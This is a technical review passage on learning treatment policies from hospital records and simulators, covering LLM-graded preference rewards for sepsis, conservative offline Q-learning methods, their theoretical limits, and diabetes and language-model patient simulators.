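Tan and colleagues apply preference learning to hospital records under the name CN-PR, for Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, acts as the judge. For each stay, it receives the parts of the discharge summary that describe the illness, its course and the patient's condition at the end, along with a few facts such as the length of stay. Its instructions define five grades:

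- 1: sudden or early death, possibly avoidable
- 2: death after a long or inevitable decline
- 3: survival with severe lasting damage, such as a new need for dialysis, or a move to hospice care
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with good recovery

The model also rates, from 0 to 1, how much the summary reveals about the treatment of sepsis. One patient needed norepinephrine briefly, received two coronary stents and went home. The model gave this stay a grade of 4 and a relevance of 0.82.

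These grades contain value judgements. A sudden death ranks below a slow one because it may point to a failure of care, though it is not necessarily worse for the patient. A reward fitted to the grades will still tend to favour the slow death. The grade also covers the whole hospital stay, while the trajectory covers at most 72 hours, so a complication two weeks later can lower the reward for doses given at the start.

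The program then pairs trajectories that have different grades and fits the reward with a modified Bradley–Terry loss. For a pair with grades $y_i > y_j$ and relevance ratings $\eta_i$ and $\eta_j$, the loss is

$$w_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{\,m_{ij} - (R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j))}\right)$$

$$w_{ij} = (y_i - y_j)\,\eta_i \eta_j, \qquad m_{ij} = m_0 + k\,(y_i - y_j)$$

With a weight $w_{ij}$ of 1 and a margin $m_{ij}$ of 0, this is the ordinary loss. The weight gives more influence to pairs with very different grades and informative summaries. For example, grades of 5 and 2 with relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. The margin, which depends on the constants $m_0$ and $k$, requires a larger difference in returns where the grades differ more. For returns of 2 and 1, a margin of 1 raises the loss before weighting from 0.31 to 0.69, so the program keeps pushing the returns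 apart. A separate penalty on the squared rewards stops them from growing without limit.

The reward function is a small neural network that takes 48 patient variables and the two dose levels and outputs one number per step. After fitting it, the researchers clip the most extreme values and squeeze the rest into the range from −1 to 1 with $\tanh(r/c)$, where $c$ is a constant. This keeps the order of individual steps but can change the order of trajectories. For example, a three-step trajectory with rewards of 3, 0 and 0 has a higher total than one with 0.9 at each step (3.0 against 2.7), but after squeezing with $c = 1$ the totals are about 1.0 and 2.1. Because the comparisons don't determine how reward is spread over time, squeezing can reverse a ranking that the fit got right.

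Finally, the researchers split the 25,370 stays into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trained a policy with conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that applies pessimism. They trained three more policies in the same way with handwritten rewards. One used survival alone, another combined it with SOFA and lactate, and the third combined it with NEWS2, a score for abnormal vital signs.

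### Checking the grades and the reward

To check the grades, three clinicians independently graded 150 summaries on the same scale. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.910 between the language model and the clinicians, and 0.917 among the clinicians. Agreement about relevance was lower, at 0.661 and 0.684 respectively.

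The language model therefore grades summaries about as consistently as clinicians do. But the clinicians read the same text and applied the same definitions, so their agreement cannot show that the summaries are accurate or that the grades measure patient benefit. Some agreement is also easy to reach, because grades 1 and 2 are for patients who died and the other three are for survivors.

The next check was whether the fitted reward reproduces the grades for patients in the test set. The rank correlation between the two was 0.63, which is substantial but leaves many patients out of order. Tan and colleagues also correlated each trajectory's total reward with recorded outcomes:

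| Reward | Death in hospital | Days without organ support | Average vasopressor dose | Discharge destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 and survival | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| CN-PR with shuffled grades | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

Days without organ support are days in the first week on which the patient was alive and needed no vasopressor, ventilator or dialysis. A higher score for discharge destination means a more independent life, and home scores highest. The correlations with death look low, even for the reward that consists only of survival, because of how rank correlation works. When about 15% of patients die, as they did here, a score with few ties cannot have a rank correlation with death much stronger than 0.6, even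 if it separates survivors from the dead perfectly.

CN-PR has the strongest correlation with every outcome in the table except death. The result for discharge destination is less impressive because the reward partly reproduces information that the judge already had. The summaries include where the patient went, and the language model's instructions cover how to take this into account.

For the last row of the table, the researchers shuffled the grades randomly among the patients and fitted the reward again. The correlations almost disappeared, so the fitting procedure alone does not explain the correlations found with the original grades. This control shows that the grades contain relevant information, but grades that reflected only how ill patients were on arrival would also pass it.

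A further test used 4,404 sepsis patients from a hospital in Amsterdam. The Dutch database lacks a few of the variables, so the researchers fitted a second version of the reward to the Boston data without those variables and applied it unchanged in Amsterdam. It had a correlation of −0.69 with death and 0.74 with days without organ support. The handwritten rewards also had higher correlations in Amsterdam, so part of the increase reflects the different patients. Still, a reward learned from American discharge summaries ranked Dutch patients well, which is good evidence that it does not depend on one hospital's documentation habits.

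### What the policy results mean

Each of the four policies maximises a different reward, so comparing their estimated values would be meaningless. Tan and colleagues instead measured how far the doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations, and whether patients did worse when the distance was larger. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of severity.

For the CN-PR policy, an increase of one standard deviation in this distance was associated with about 62% higher odds of death, compared with 65% for both the survival-only policy and the SOFA-and-lactate policy, so CN-PR had no advantage in mortality. It did better on recovery, where the same increase was associated with 0.84 fewer days without organ support, compared with 0.62 and 0.64 for the other two policies, and with 7.8 more hours until the end of shock, compared with 5.1 and 5.4. In Amsterdam, where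 the researchers retrained all the policies on local data, the differences in recovery were smaller but in the same direction.

These associations do not show that patients would have recovered sooner if doctors had followed the policy, since doctors may depart from it most often when a patient is doing badly. As a control, the researchers included a policy that picks doses at random, and patients whose treatment was *further* from its choices came out of shock 4.2 hours sooner per standard deviation. Random doses contain no medical knowledge, so the distance must partly measure something about the patients. Severity is a likely candidate, because mildly ill patients receive little or no vasopressor and are therefore far from a policy that often recommends a lot.

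### Ranking patients and judging treatments

These checks are not enough to justify optimising treatment against the reward, because they compare total rewards between patients, while the optimiser compares 25 treatments for a patient in a single state. A reward could rank patients well just by reflecting how ill they are, even if everything it implied about doses were wrong. Fitting a second reward without the doses would show how much of the 0.63 correlation comes from the patients' condition alone.

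The problem is greatest for high doses, which doctors rarely gave in this study. The reward for these doses often depends on extrapolation from other patients and doses, and correlations computed on recorded trajectories cannot test it properly.

Tan and colleagues examined how the reward changes with the dose. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, the reward falls as fluid and vasopressor doses rise. For patients with a score above 15, moderate doses receive a higher reward than minimal ones. They consider this pattern clinically plausible, and it is, because a patient with healthy organs rarely needs much vasopressor.

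But the same pattern could arise from which patients received the drug. Suppose a few patients with low SOFA scores start bleeding internally, and doctors give them high doses of vasopressor. Some die, and their summaries get low grades. If the 48 variables do not reveal the bleeding, the program can fit these grades by lowering the reward for high doses, even if the drug kept some of the patients alive. This is confounding by indication, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge may remain in their evaluation. Pessimism would make the mistake worse. High doses are rare in patients with low SOFA scores, so conservative Q-learning would lower the estimated value of those doses even further.

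## Optimising the policy on historical records

Once every recorded step has a reward, an optimiser can search for the policy with the highest expected return. Many medical projects use a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each treatment in each state and recommends the treatment with the highest estimate. The basic algorithm can fail badly on a fixed set of records, so most offline algorithms restrict it or make it more conservative.

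### Q-learning on a fixed dataset

The program works with rows of the form $(s, a, r, s')$: a patient's state, the treatment, the reward and the state at the next step. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from giving treatment $a$ now and the best treatments afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In other words, a treatment is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best treatment in the state that follows. The program does not know $Q^*$, so it starts with an arbitrary function $Q_0$, often a neural network, and improves it in rounds. In round $k$, it takes two steps:

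1. For each row $i$, it computes a target, $y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s'_i, a')$. In the last row of a trajectory, the target is just the reward.
2. It fits a new function $Q_{k+1}$ that makes the sum of the squared differences $(Q_{k+1}(s_i,a_i) - y_i)^2$ as small as possible.

Once the values converge, the learned policy chooses the treatment with the highest $Q$ for each patient. Levine and colleagues describe this version, fitted Q-iteration, and variants that update $Q$ in small steps.

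Each round carries information back one step. If the only reward is for survival and $Q_0$ is zero everywhere, the first round gives a non-zero target only to the last row of each trajectory, and the outcome of an 18-step stay takes 18 rounds to reach the first dose. A learned reward that assigns a number to every step provides a training signal throughout the trajectory from the first round, but it can also introduce errors at every step.

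### How a guess becomes a recommendation

The maximum in the target is the weak point. To find it, the program needs the value of all 25 dose combinations in the next state, but the row shows only what followed the one the doctor chose. The program estimates the others from what it has learned from other patients. If hardly any similar patients received a combination, its estimated value is a guess, and researchers call the resulting error extrapolation error.

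Suppose a patient reaches a state in which doctors give either a low dose of vasopressor, worth 60 points, or a moderate one, worth 55. Nobody gives the highest dose, which would be worth 20, but the network estimates its value at 90. The maximum is then 90 instead of 60. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and no reward in between, the target for the previous row becomes 85.5 instead of 57, and the one before that becomes about 81 instead of 54. The network therefore also overvalues treatments that doctors gave to thousands of patients, because those treatments lead to a state in which it overvalues the highest dose.

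The highest estimate tends to be too high even when the estimates are right on average. If all 25 combinations are worth exactly 50 points and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will be about 70 on average. More records of the same few treatments do little to solve this. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) says a program can assign a very high value to an unfamiliar action "simply because no data exists to suggest otherwise".

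Levine and colleagues point out that only the treatments are unfamiliar during training, because all the states come from the records. Once the policy is in use, its treatments can also bring patients into unfamiliar states. They illustrate this with a program that learns from records in which every state is labelled with the best treatment. Even with these labels, the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps, since one mistake can lead to a state where more mistakes are likely. With an error rate of 1% in familiar states and 18 steps, the worst case is roughly 18² × 0.01, or about three mistakes per patient. If the program could also get labels for the states that its own policy reaches, the worst case would be about 0.18 mistakes per patient.

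Unrestricted optimisation can produce very high doses and abrupt changes in dose, as it did in a sepsis policy examined in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024). The policy, trained with DDPG, an algorithm that learns values for continuous doses, recommended more than 0.75 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute in 7.44% of cases. Doctors gave this much in 2.27%, and typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2. Nearly all of the policy's doses above 0.75 were above 0.9. Its dose changed by more than 0.75 between two steps in 21% of cases, compared with 2.45% for doctors. Extrapolation error may not be the only cause of these jumps, because a policy that considers only the patient's current state may have no record of the previous dose and no reason to stay close to it.

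Ordinary Q-learning can work offline. Levine and colleagues mention a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 recorded attempts, although further practice still improved it. But hospital datasets are usually smaller and less varied. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested algorithms on Atari games with data from a single behaviour policy, and the existing ones did worse than that policy.

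### Restricting the choice to recorded treatments

Batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ, changes which treatments the maximum may consider. The program first estimates the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, then excludes treatments that doctors rarely gave in the state in question. With a limited set of possible treatments, the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a':\ \pi_b(a' \mid s')\, \ge\, \theta \max_{a} \pi_b(a \mid s')} Q_k(s', a')$$

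Suppose doctors gave the low dose to 70% of patients in the state described above, the moderate dose to 28% and the highest dose to almost nobody. With $\theta = 0.3$, the program considers only treatments given to at least 21% of these patients, so it compares the low and moderate doses and finds the correct maximum of 60. BCQ is ordinary Q-learning at $\theta = 0$ and copies the most common treatment in each state at $\theta = 1$.

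*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) proves that such a restriction eliminates extrapolation error if each action in each state always has the same result. The learned policy then does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. Patients do not meet this condition, since two people with the same measurements can react differently to the same dose. The restriction is still useful in practice, as a version of BCQ for discrete actions did better than all the earlier algorithms in the Atari comparison.

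Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, avoids the maximum altogether. It estimates the value $V(s)$ of a state from recorded treatments only, by minimising a lopsided squared error:

$$w\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))^2, \qquad w = \begin{cases} \omega & \text{if } Q(s,a) > V(s) \\ 1-\omega & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\omega = 0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average value of the treatments that doctors gave. A higher $\omega$ moves $V(s)$ towards the value of the best of those treatments. For two equally common treatments worth 40 and 60, $V(s)$ is 50 at $\omega = 0.5$ and 58 at $\omega = 0.9$. The program then uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the target, so it never needs the value of an unrecorded treatment. It learns a policy by imitating the recorded treatments, with more weight on those with an above-average value.

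Both methods still depend on accurate estimates for recorded treatments. If three patients received an unusual dose and all happened to survive, IQL may overestimate the value of that dose. BCQ has the same problem if its estimate of $\pi_b$ overstates how common the dose was.

### Lowering doubtful values

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, leaves all 25 combinations available but changes how the program fits their values. It adds a penalty to the squared error, which for a row with the recorded treatment $a_{\text{rec}}$ is

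$$\lambda\left[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{rec}})\right]$$

The first part depends mostly on the highest values, so the program reduces the penalty by lowering high values and raising the value of the treatment the doctor gave. If three doses have estimated values of 1, 1 and 3 and the doctor gave the first, the third accounts for 79% of the sum of exponentials, and its value falls most. If many patients in the records received a treatment and did well, the squared error counteracts the penalty on that treatment, but an untried treatment has no data to counteract it.

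The expression in brackets is also the usual loss for training a program to imitate doctors, where $e^{Q}$ determines each treatment's probability. A very large $\lambda$ therefore makes CQL imitate doctors. A small $\lambda$ gives little protection, and *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that CQL may still assign high values to treatments with weak support in the records.

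A more direct form of pessimism subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each treatment's estimated reward. Suppose treatment A has an average reward of 0.6 over 500 patients, and treatment B has an average of 0.8 over four. Ordinary Q-learning picks B. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of patients given the treatment, A scores about 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56 and B scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30, so the program picks A.

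Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm that applies this idea at every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\left\{\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right] - b(s,a),\ 0 \right\}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average over the next states in the records, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The penalty $b(s,a)$ is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the records contain treatment $a$ in state $s$. Because the penalty also lowers the values of earlier rows, the program also avoids treatments that lead to poorly documented states.

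Counting works only if many patients share a state. With 48 continuous measurements, hardly any two patients are identical, so researchers need another measure of uncertainty. Pace and colleagues train several models on different random samples of the records and use the largest disagreement between them as that measure. This is practical, but if the models all make the same mistake, the penalty is too small.

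The size of the penalty also matters. With $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.60, so B wins again. Tripling all rewards while keeping the penalty at $1/\sqrt{n}$ has a similar effect, with A scoring about 1.76 and B scoring 1.90. An ideal optimiser would choose the same treatment after this change in scale, but here the choice changes. This is a problem for a learned reward, because its scale may depend on how the researchers limited its size during fitting.

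### How far the learned policy can fall short

Pessimism also gives a provable limit on how much worse the learned policy $\hat\pi$ can be than the best policy $\pi^*$, provided the pessimistic estimate never exceeds a policy's true value. Suppose $\pi^*$ is worth 80 points and its pessimistic estimate is 65. The program picks the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate, which must be at least 65, so that policy's true value is also at least 65. The shortfall is therefore at most 15 points, the amount by which the pessimistic estimate undervalues $\pi^*$.

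The two-term limit that Pace and colleagues prove for learned rewards rests on this argument. With the constants and logarithmic factors included, and for judges who compare randomly chosen pairs of recorded trajectories, it is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \underbrace{H R_{\max}\, C_T \sqrt{\frac{c_T}{N_o}\log\frac{H\,\mathcal{N}_T}{\delta}}}_{\text{transition term}} \;+\; \underbrace{2\kappa\, C_R \sqrt{\frac{c_R}{N_p}\log\frac{\mathcal{N}_R}{\delta}}}_{\text{reward term}}$$

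As before, $H$ is the number of steps, $R_{\max}$ the highest possible return, $N_o$ and $N_p$ the numbers of recorded transitions and comparisons, and $C_T$ and $C_R$ the coverage coefficients. The full version adds these symbols:

- $\mathcal{N}_T$ and $\mathcal{N}_R$ measure how many different transition models and reward functions the program can choose from.
- $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the limit fails, and $c_T$ and $c_R$ are constants.
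- $\kappa$ reflects how hard it is to infer the size of a difference in return from preferences.

The last of these, $\kappa$, can be large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge almost always prefers the better of two trajectories with very different returns, so the judgement reveals little about how much better it is. $\kappa$ is about 5 when the highest possible return is 1 and about 150 when it is 5.

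$C_T$ compares the transition model's error on the states and treatments the best policy would produce with its error on those in the records. It cannot exceed the largest ratio between how often a combination of state and treatment would occur under the best policy and how often it occurs in the records. If doctors already follow the best policy, this ratio is 1. If a combination would make up 20% of steps under the best policy but only 1% in the records, its ratio is 20. When $C_T$ doubles, researchers need four times as many records to keep the transition term the same.

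$C_R$ does the same for uncertainty about preferences, and it can be much larger because judges compare whole trajectories. Suppose doctors choose the best policy's treatment half the time at each of 18 steps, independently of earlier choices. Each treatment is then common, but only one patient in 262,144 receives the whole sequence. Probably none of the 25,370 sepsis stays that Tan and colleagues used would include it. In theory, $C_R$ drops out if judges compare suitable trajectories simulated in the learned transition model, but $C_T$ remains.

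Better algorithms can only partly make up for poor coverage. For a known reward and a limited number of states, Chi and colleagues show that the number of records needed grows in proportion to their own coverage coefficient $C^*$, the largest ratio of the kind just described. They also show that, in the worst case, no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer. However, the records need to cover only what the best policy would do, not all 25 combinations in every state.

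These guarantees depend on assumptions that medicine may not meet. One of them, realisability, is that the program can represent the true reward, the true transition model and the best policy. Suppose judges care whether a patient could walk before falling ill, but the state does not include this. No function of the state then equals their reward, and more comparisons cannot fix this, even though the reward term goes to zero. The "true reward" in the theorem is also only the one that explains the judges' preferences. If the judges consistently overlook lasting kidney damage, the theorem guarantees a policy that is nearly the best by a standard that ignores such damage.

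### A sepsis policy confined to familiar states

Yan and colleagues try to keep both treatments and states close to the records. Their method, Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning, first fits a "guardian", a classifier that identifies which combinations of state and dose lie in a region with enough data. It then searches for the highest-return policy that rarely leaves this region and that limits a penalty for oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. These limits apply to expected values over all patients, so they do not rule out dangerous values in an individual.

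The researchers used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and a handwritten reward, the inverse of the SOFA score. They trained the policy in a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from similar patients in the records. Without the guardian, the policy matched almost none of the doctors' decisions, and its vasopressor dose changed over ten times as much between steps as the doctors' did. With the guardian, it matched 55% of their decisions, and its doses changed about as much as the doctors' did. This is strong evidence that the region constraint keeps the policy close to existing practice.

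The paper's main result is a 78% reduction in estimated mortality, from 6.32% under the doctors to 1.38% under the policy. There are several reasons to doubt this result, which, taken literally, would mean that better doses of fluid and vasopressor could have prevented nearly four in five of the deaths with no change in antibiotics or any other treatment.

The main problem is that the researchers estimated mortality with the same kind of simulator they had used for training, built from similar patients. If the simulator wrongly predicts that patients survive after certain doses, the optimiser can learn to choose those doses, and the evaluation will wrongly count those patients as survivors too. The other results are consistent with this. Estimated mortality was between 4.81% and 5.53% for four policies based on CQL, which did not train in the simulator, compared with 1.38% and 2.32% for the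 two guarded policies that did. Training in a simulator may also produce better policies, but this evaluation cannot distinguish the two explanations.

The simulator also lacks information that doctors use to choose the dose. Its 13 variables include oxygen levels, urine output and age, but not blood pressure or lactate. A patient in shock and a stable one can therefore have similar values in the simulator. Because stable patients tend to receive less vasopressor and survive more often, the simulator may wrongly predict that lower doses improve survival, an error known as confounding by indication.

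The estimate includes only deaths within a simulated trajectory, which covers about 80 hours. Its standard deviation of 0.48 percentage points comes from five runs with different random seeds and does not include the simulator's error. Adding the guardian did not consistently lower estimated mortality; with ordinary CQL, it raised the estimate from 4.86% to 5.53%.

### A diuretic policy that usually defers to doctors

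Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) took on a more modest project and got a more credible result in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. Their method, PROP-RL, makes one daily decision, whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid through the kidneys. The data cover 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan by adults who needed oxygen, and the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death. The researchers trained the policy on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019.

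PROP-RL groups patients into 60 states and combines BCQ with a penalty for uncertainty. The policy leaves the decision to doctors in 36 of these states, where the choice appears to make little difference to survival. In another 22, it recommended what most doctors already did. In the remaining two, it went against the majority, always recommending the drug where doctors gave it about a third of the time. Overall, the policy's choices differed from the average doctor's slightly less often than doctors' choices differed from each other's.

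The researchers estimated that the policy would lower mortality in the test data from 6.2% to 5.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, so it narrowly includes zero. In the 2,152 stays that passed through one of the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, a reduction with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 2.75 points. This smaller group accounts for about 34 of the estimated 35 fewer deaths among all test patients, so almost all of the estimated benefit comes from stays in which the policy disagreed with most doctors at some point.

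This makes the result easy to examine, because clinicians can ask why their colleagues withheld the drug in two specific states. The patients there were older and had mildly impaired kidneys, which might explain why. The researchers suggest that these patients may still have benefited, since high levels of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, indicated too much fluid. That is plausible for one state, where BNP averaged 540 compared with 397 among all patients, but less so for the other, where it averaged 406.

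When the method did not defer to doctors, none of the four versions the researchers tried produced a usable policy, because the policies departed so far from recorded care that too little data remained to evaluate them. The other safeguards also mattered. When the researchers kept the deferral but used a single split of the data and a single definition of the states, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the doctors' 6.2%.

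### What caution costs

A pessimistic program can reject the better treatment. In an example from Pace and colleagues, one treatment succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%. The success rate estimated from the records is 50% for both, with an uncertainty of 40 percentage points for the first and 10 for the second. The program subtracts the uncertainty from each estimate, getting 10% and 40%, and so chooses the second treatment.

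Cautious methods therefore tend to refine current practice rather than find new treatments. Levine and colleagues warn that every policy close to the behaviour policy may be much worse than the best one the data could support. Yan and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their method may miss treatments beyond what doctors already do. Their claim that CQL can only imitate doctors is too strong, because CQL still uses the reward, and its policy had lower mortality than the doctors in their own simulator. But a stronger penalty does limit how much the reward can change the policy.

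Researchers have to decide how much caution is enough, but scores on simulated patients give them limited guidance. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) uses a sepsis benchmark built from MIMIC-III and describes its own scores as "not clinical evidence".

Pessimism also fails to distinguish an unproven treatment from a bad one. Treatment B averaged 0.8 over four patients, and with the $1/\sqrt{n}$ penalty it would overtake A if it kept that average over 17. An offline program cannot collect data from another 13 patients, so it will keep recommending A.

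## Optimising and testing the policy in simulation

A simulator takes a patient's state and a treatment and returns the patient's next state. It can produce another 13 virtual patients in a fraction of a second, or another million. A program can try any treatment on them and correct its mistakes, and researchers can follow a finished policy from the first dose to the last. But the virtual patients' responses come from the simulator's assumptions, not from new observations.

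Some simulators get these assumptions from physiological equations and others from a model fitted to hospital records. In some recent work, a language model simulates the patient.

### Equations for glucose and insulin

The type 1 diabetes simulator from the Universities of Virginia and Padova belongs to the first group. It is designed to test the artificial pancreas, a system in which an algorithm reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose of an insulin pump. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the original version. Its equations model the movement of glucose from the stomach through the gut into the blood, and then into the tissues. Insulin reduces the liver's output of glucose and increases the tissues' uptake. Further models add the errors of commercial glucose sensors and the delay before insulin injected under the skin reaches the blood.

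Each virtual patient is a set of values for the model's 26 free parameters, such as sensitivity to insulin. There are 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, whose parameters cover the range researchers have observed in people with the disease.

A policy can learn from this simulator how much insulin to give and when, including in extreme situations that would be dangerous to create in a person. Unlike hospital records, the simulator's equations also give a response to every dose, however rarely doctors use it. That response is only right if the equations still hold at that dose.

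The simulator's original equations were less accurate at low glucose levels, which are the main danger of too much insulin. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that patients in artificial pancreas trials had low glucose much more often than the virtual patients did. Because the 2008 version understated this risk, a policy trained on it could have learned to give too much insulin. According to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, the 2013 revision changed the effect of insulin below a certain glucose level and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

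Kovatchev and colleagues also left out daily changes in insulin sensitivity because nobody had measured them well enough. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that, as a result, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner until the 2017 version of the simulator. Exercise was missing too, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. A policy trained on virtual patients who don't respond to exercise cannot learn to allow for a walk after lunch.

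### What the US regulator accepted

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted this simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing of control algorithms for the artificial pancreas. Papers often call the simulator "FDA-approved", which is broader than this decision. In April 2008, the agency allowed a human study to go ahead solely on the basis of simulated tests, which Kovatchev and colleagues describe as a precedent.

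According to a slide by Kovatchev, hosted by UConn Health (2019), the acceptance covers using the simulator to approximate how people use glucose and insulin, how sensors under the skin perform, and how insulin enters the body from under the skin. The list does not include the long-term effects of a treatment or any other disease.

In its November 2012 guidance on artificial pancreas systems, the FDA considers simulation a reasonable nonclinical tool that can justify starting or expanding human trials, and recommends that developers submit their model for review before using it. The guidance is not binding, and it still describes a series of clinical studies before a system reaches the market. Kovatchev and colleagues agree that simulation is "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials".

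The acceptance therefore lets a good simulated result replace an animal experiment, but it does not establish that any particular policy is safe. It also concerns testing, whereas reinforcement learning often uses the same simulator for training. For example, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* evaluates a learned insulin policy on 20 virtual patients from an open-source copy of the simulator. As with Yan and colleagues' sepsis policy, testing a policy on the simulator used to train it will not reveal the simulator's errors.

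Simulated tests are better at exposing bad policies than at confirming good ones. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) tested language models on choosing insulin doses in a simulated diabetes task. Some matched or outperformed programs trained by reinforcement learning, but they also confused units and made unsafe dosing decisions. The simulation exposed these errors without putting patients at risk. Luo also compared common reinforcement learning algorithms on four simulated tasks, covering cancer, sepsis and diabetes, and varied the noise, the missing measurements and the patients' responses to drugs. The algorithms performed inconsistently, so a good result under one set of assumptions may not carry over to another.

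### Language models as patients

Language models can also simulate patients. *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives one model a clinical scenario that defines the patient's true condition. A second model, acting as the doctor, sees only the conversation and has to identify the condition by asking questions.

An evaluator scores each of the doctor model's replies on eight aspects, including safety, medical accuracy and empathy. A reply that fails on safety gets −1, however good it is otherwise, and one that fails on reasoning or accuracy gets −0.75. At the end of the conversation, a correct diagnosis earns 1 point, a partly correct one earns 0.5 and a wrong one earns 0. The program then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

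A policy can learn from this which questions to ask, in what order, and how to respond to the answers, none of which it can learn from equations for glucose. The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 36.3 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, while a specialised medical model with 70 billion parameters scored 26.4.

But a benchmark score does not show that the simulated patients behave like real ones. People forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and hide things they are ashamed of. If the language model describes every heart attack in textbook terms, the policy will learn to recognise textbook descriptions. The simulated patient also has no body, so when it says that it feels better after a drug, this is just a plausible continuation of the conversation and cannot be used to choose a dose.

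### Showing imagined trajectories to a judge

For sepsis, researchers usually fit the simulator to patient records. The model predicts what will happen after a treatment from what happened to similar patients who received it. A policy can learn from the model how to combine and time the treatments that doctors often gave. For treatments they rarely or never gave, the model's predictions are based on little or no data. Confounding by indication can also distort its predictions.

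Pace and colleagues found another use for such a model, which is to choose what to ask the judges when learning a reward. The usual approach takes pairs of trajectories from the records. Their method, Sim-OPRL, has the judge compare trajectories that never happened:

1. The program fits five transition models to different random samples of the records, and five reward functions to the comparisons it has so far.
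2. For each reward function, it finds the policy with the highest return in the fitted model, with a penalty where the transition models disagree.
3. It simulates ten trajectories under each of these policies and picks the pair on which the reward functions disagree most.
4. The judge says which trajectory is better, the program refits the reward functions, and the cycle repeats.

This concentrates the questions on policies that might be the best. It avoids imagined trajectories in which the model is unreliable, and comparisons between two poor courses of treatment. Pace and colleagues add that hospitals may prefer to show experts synthetic patients because access to real records is restricted.

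The researchers tested the method on a sepsis simulator with handwritten rules. A virtual patient has a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, and may have diabetes. Antibiotics, vasopressors and a ventilator can each be on or off. For instance, starting a vasopressor has a 70% chance of returning low blood pressure to normal in a patient without diabetes. A patient with three or more abnormal measurements dies. The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories with a nearly optimal policy, treated them as the hospital records and withheld the rewards.

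They then counted how many comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Over six runs, Sim-OPRL needed about 225, while a method that picked the most uncertain pairs from the records needed about 642. A third method, which could run its policies in the true environment, needed about 75.

The third method needs fewer comparisons because its trajectories also provide new data about how patients respond. Each time it tries a policy, it adds the results to its data and retrains its transition model, so the model improves in the states that good policies reach. Sim-OPRL's transition model stays the same no matter how many comparisons it collects.

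The theory shows how much this can matter. Let $\epsilon$ be the shortfall that the researchers are willing to accept and $\epsilon_T$ the shortfall that would remain if the program knew the true reward but still had to use the fitted transition model. The number of comparisons needed is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2}$$

With $\epsilon = 20$, an $\epsilon_T$ of 8.5 points would triple the number of comparisons. The 8.5 is illustrative, because the experiment did not measure $\epsilon_T$ for sepsis. In a hospital, the 150 extra judgements would be a small burden, since the alternative is to try unfinished policies on patients.

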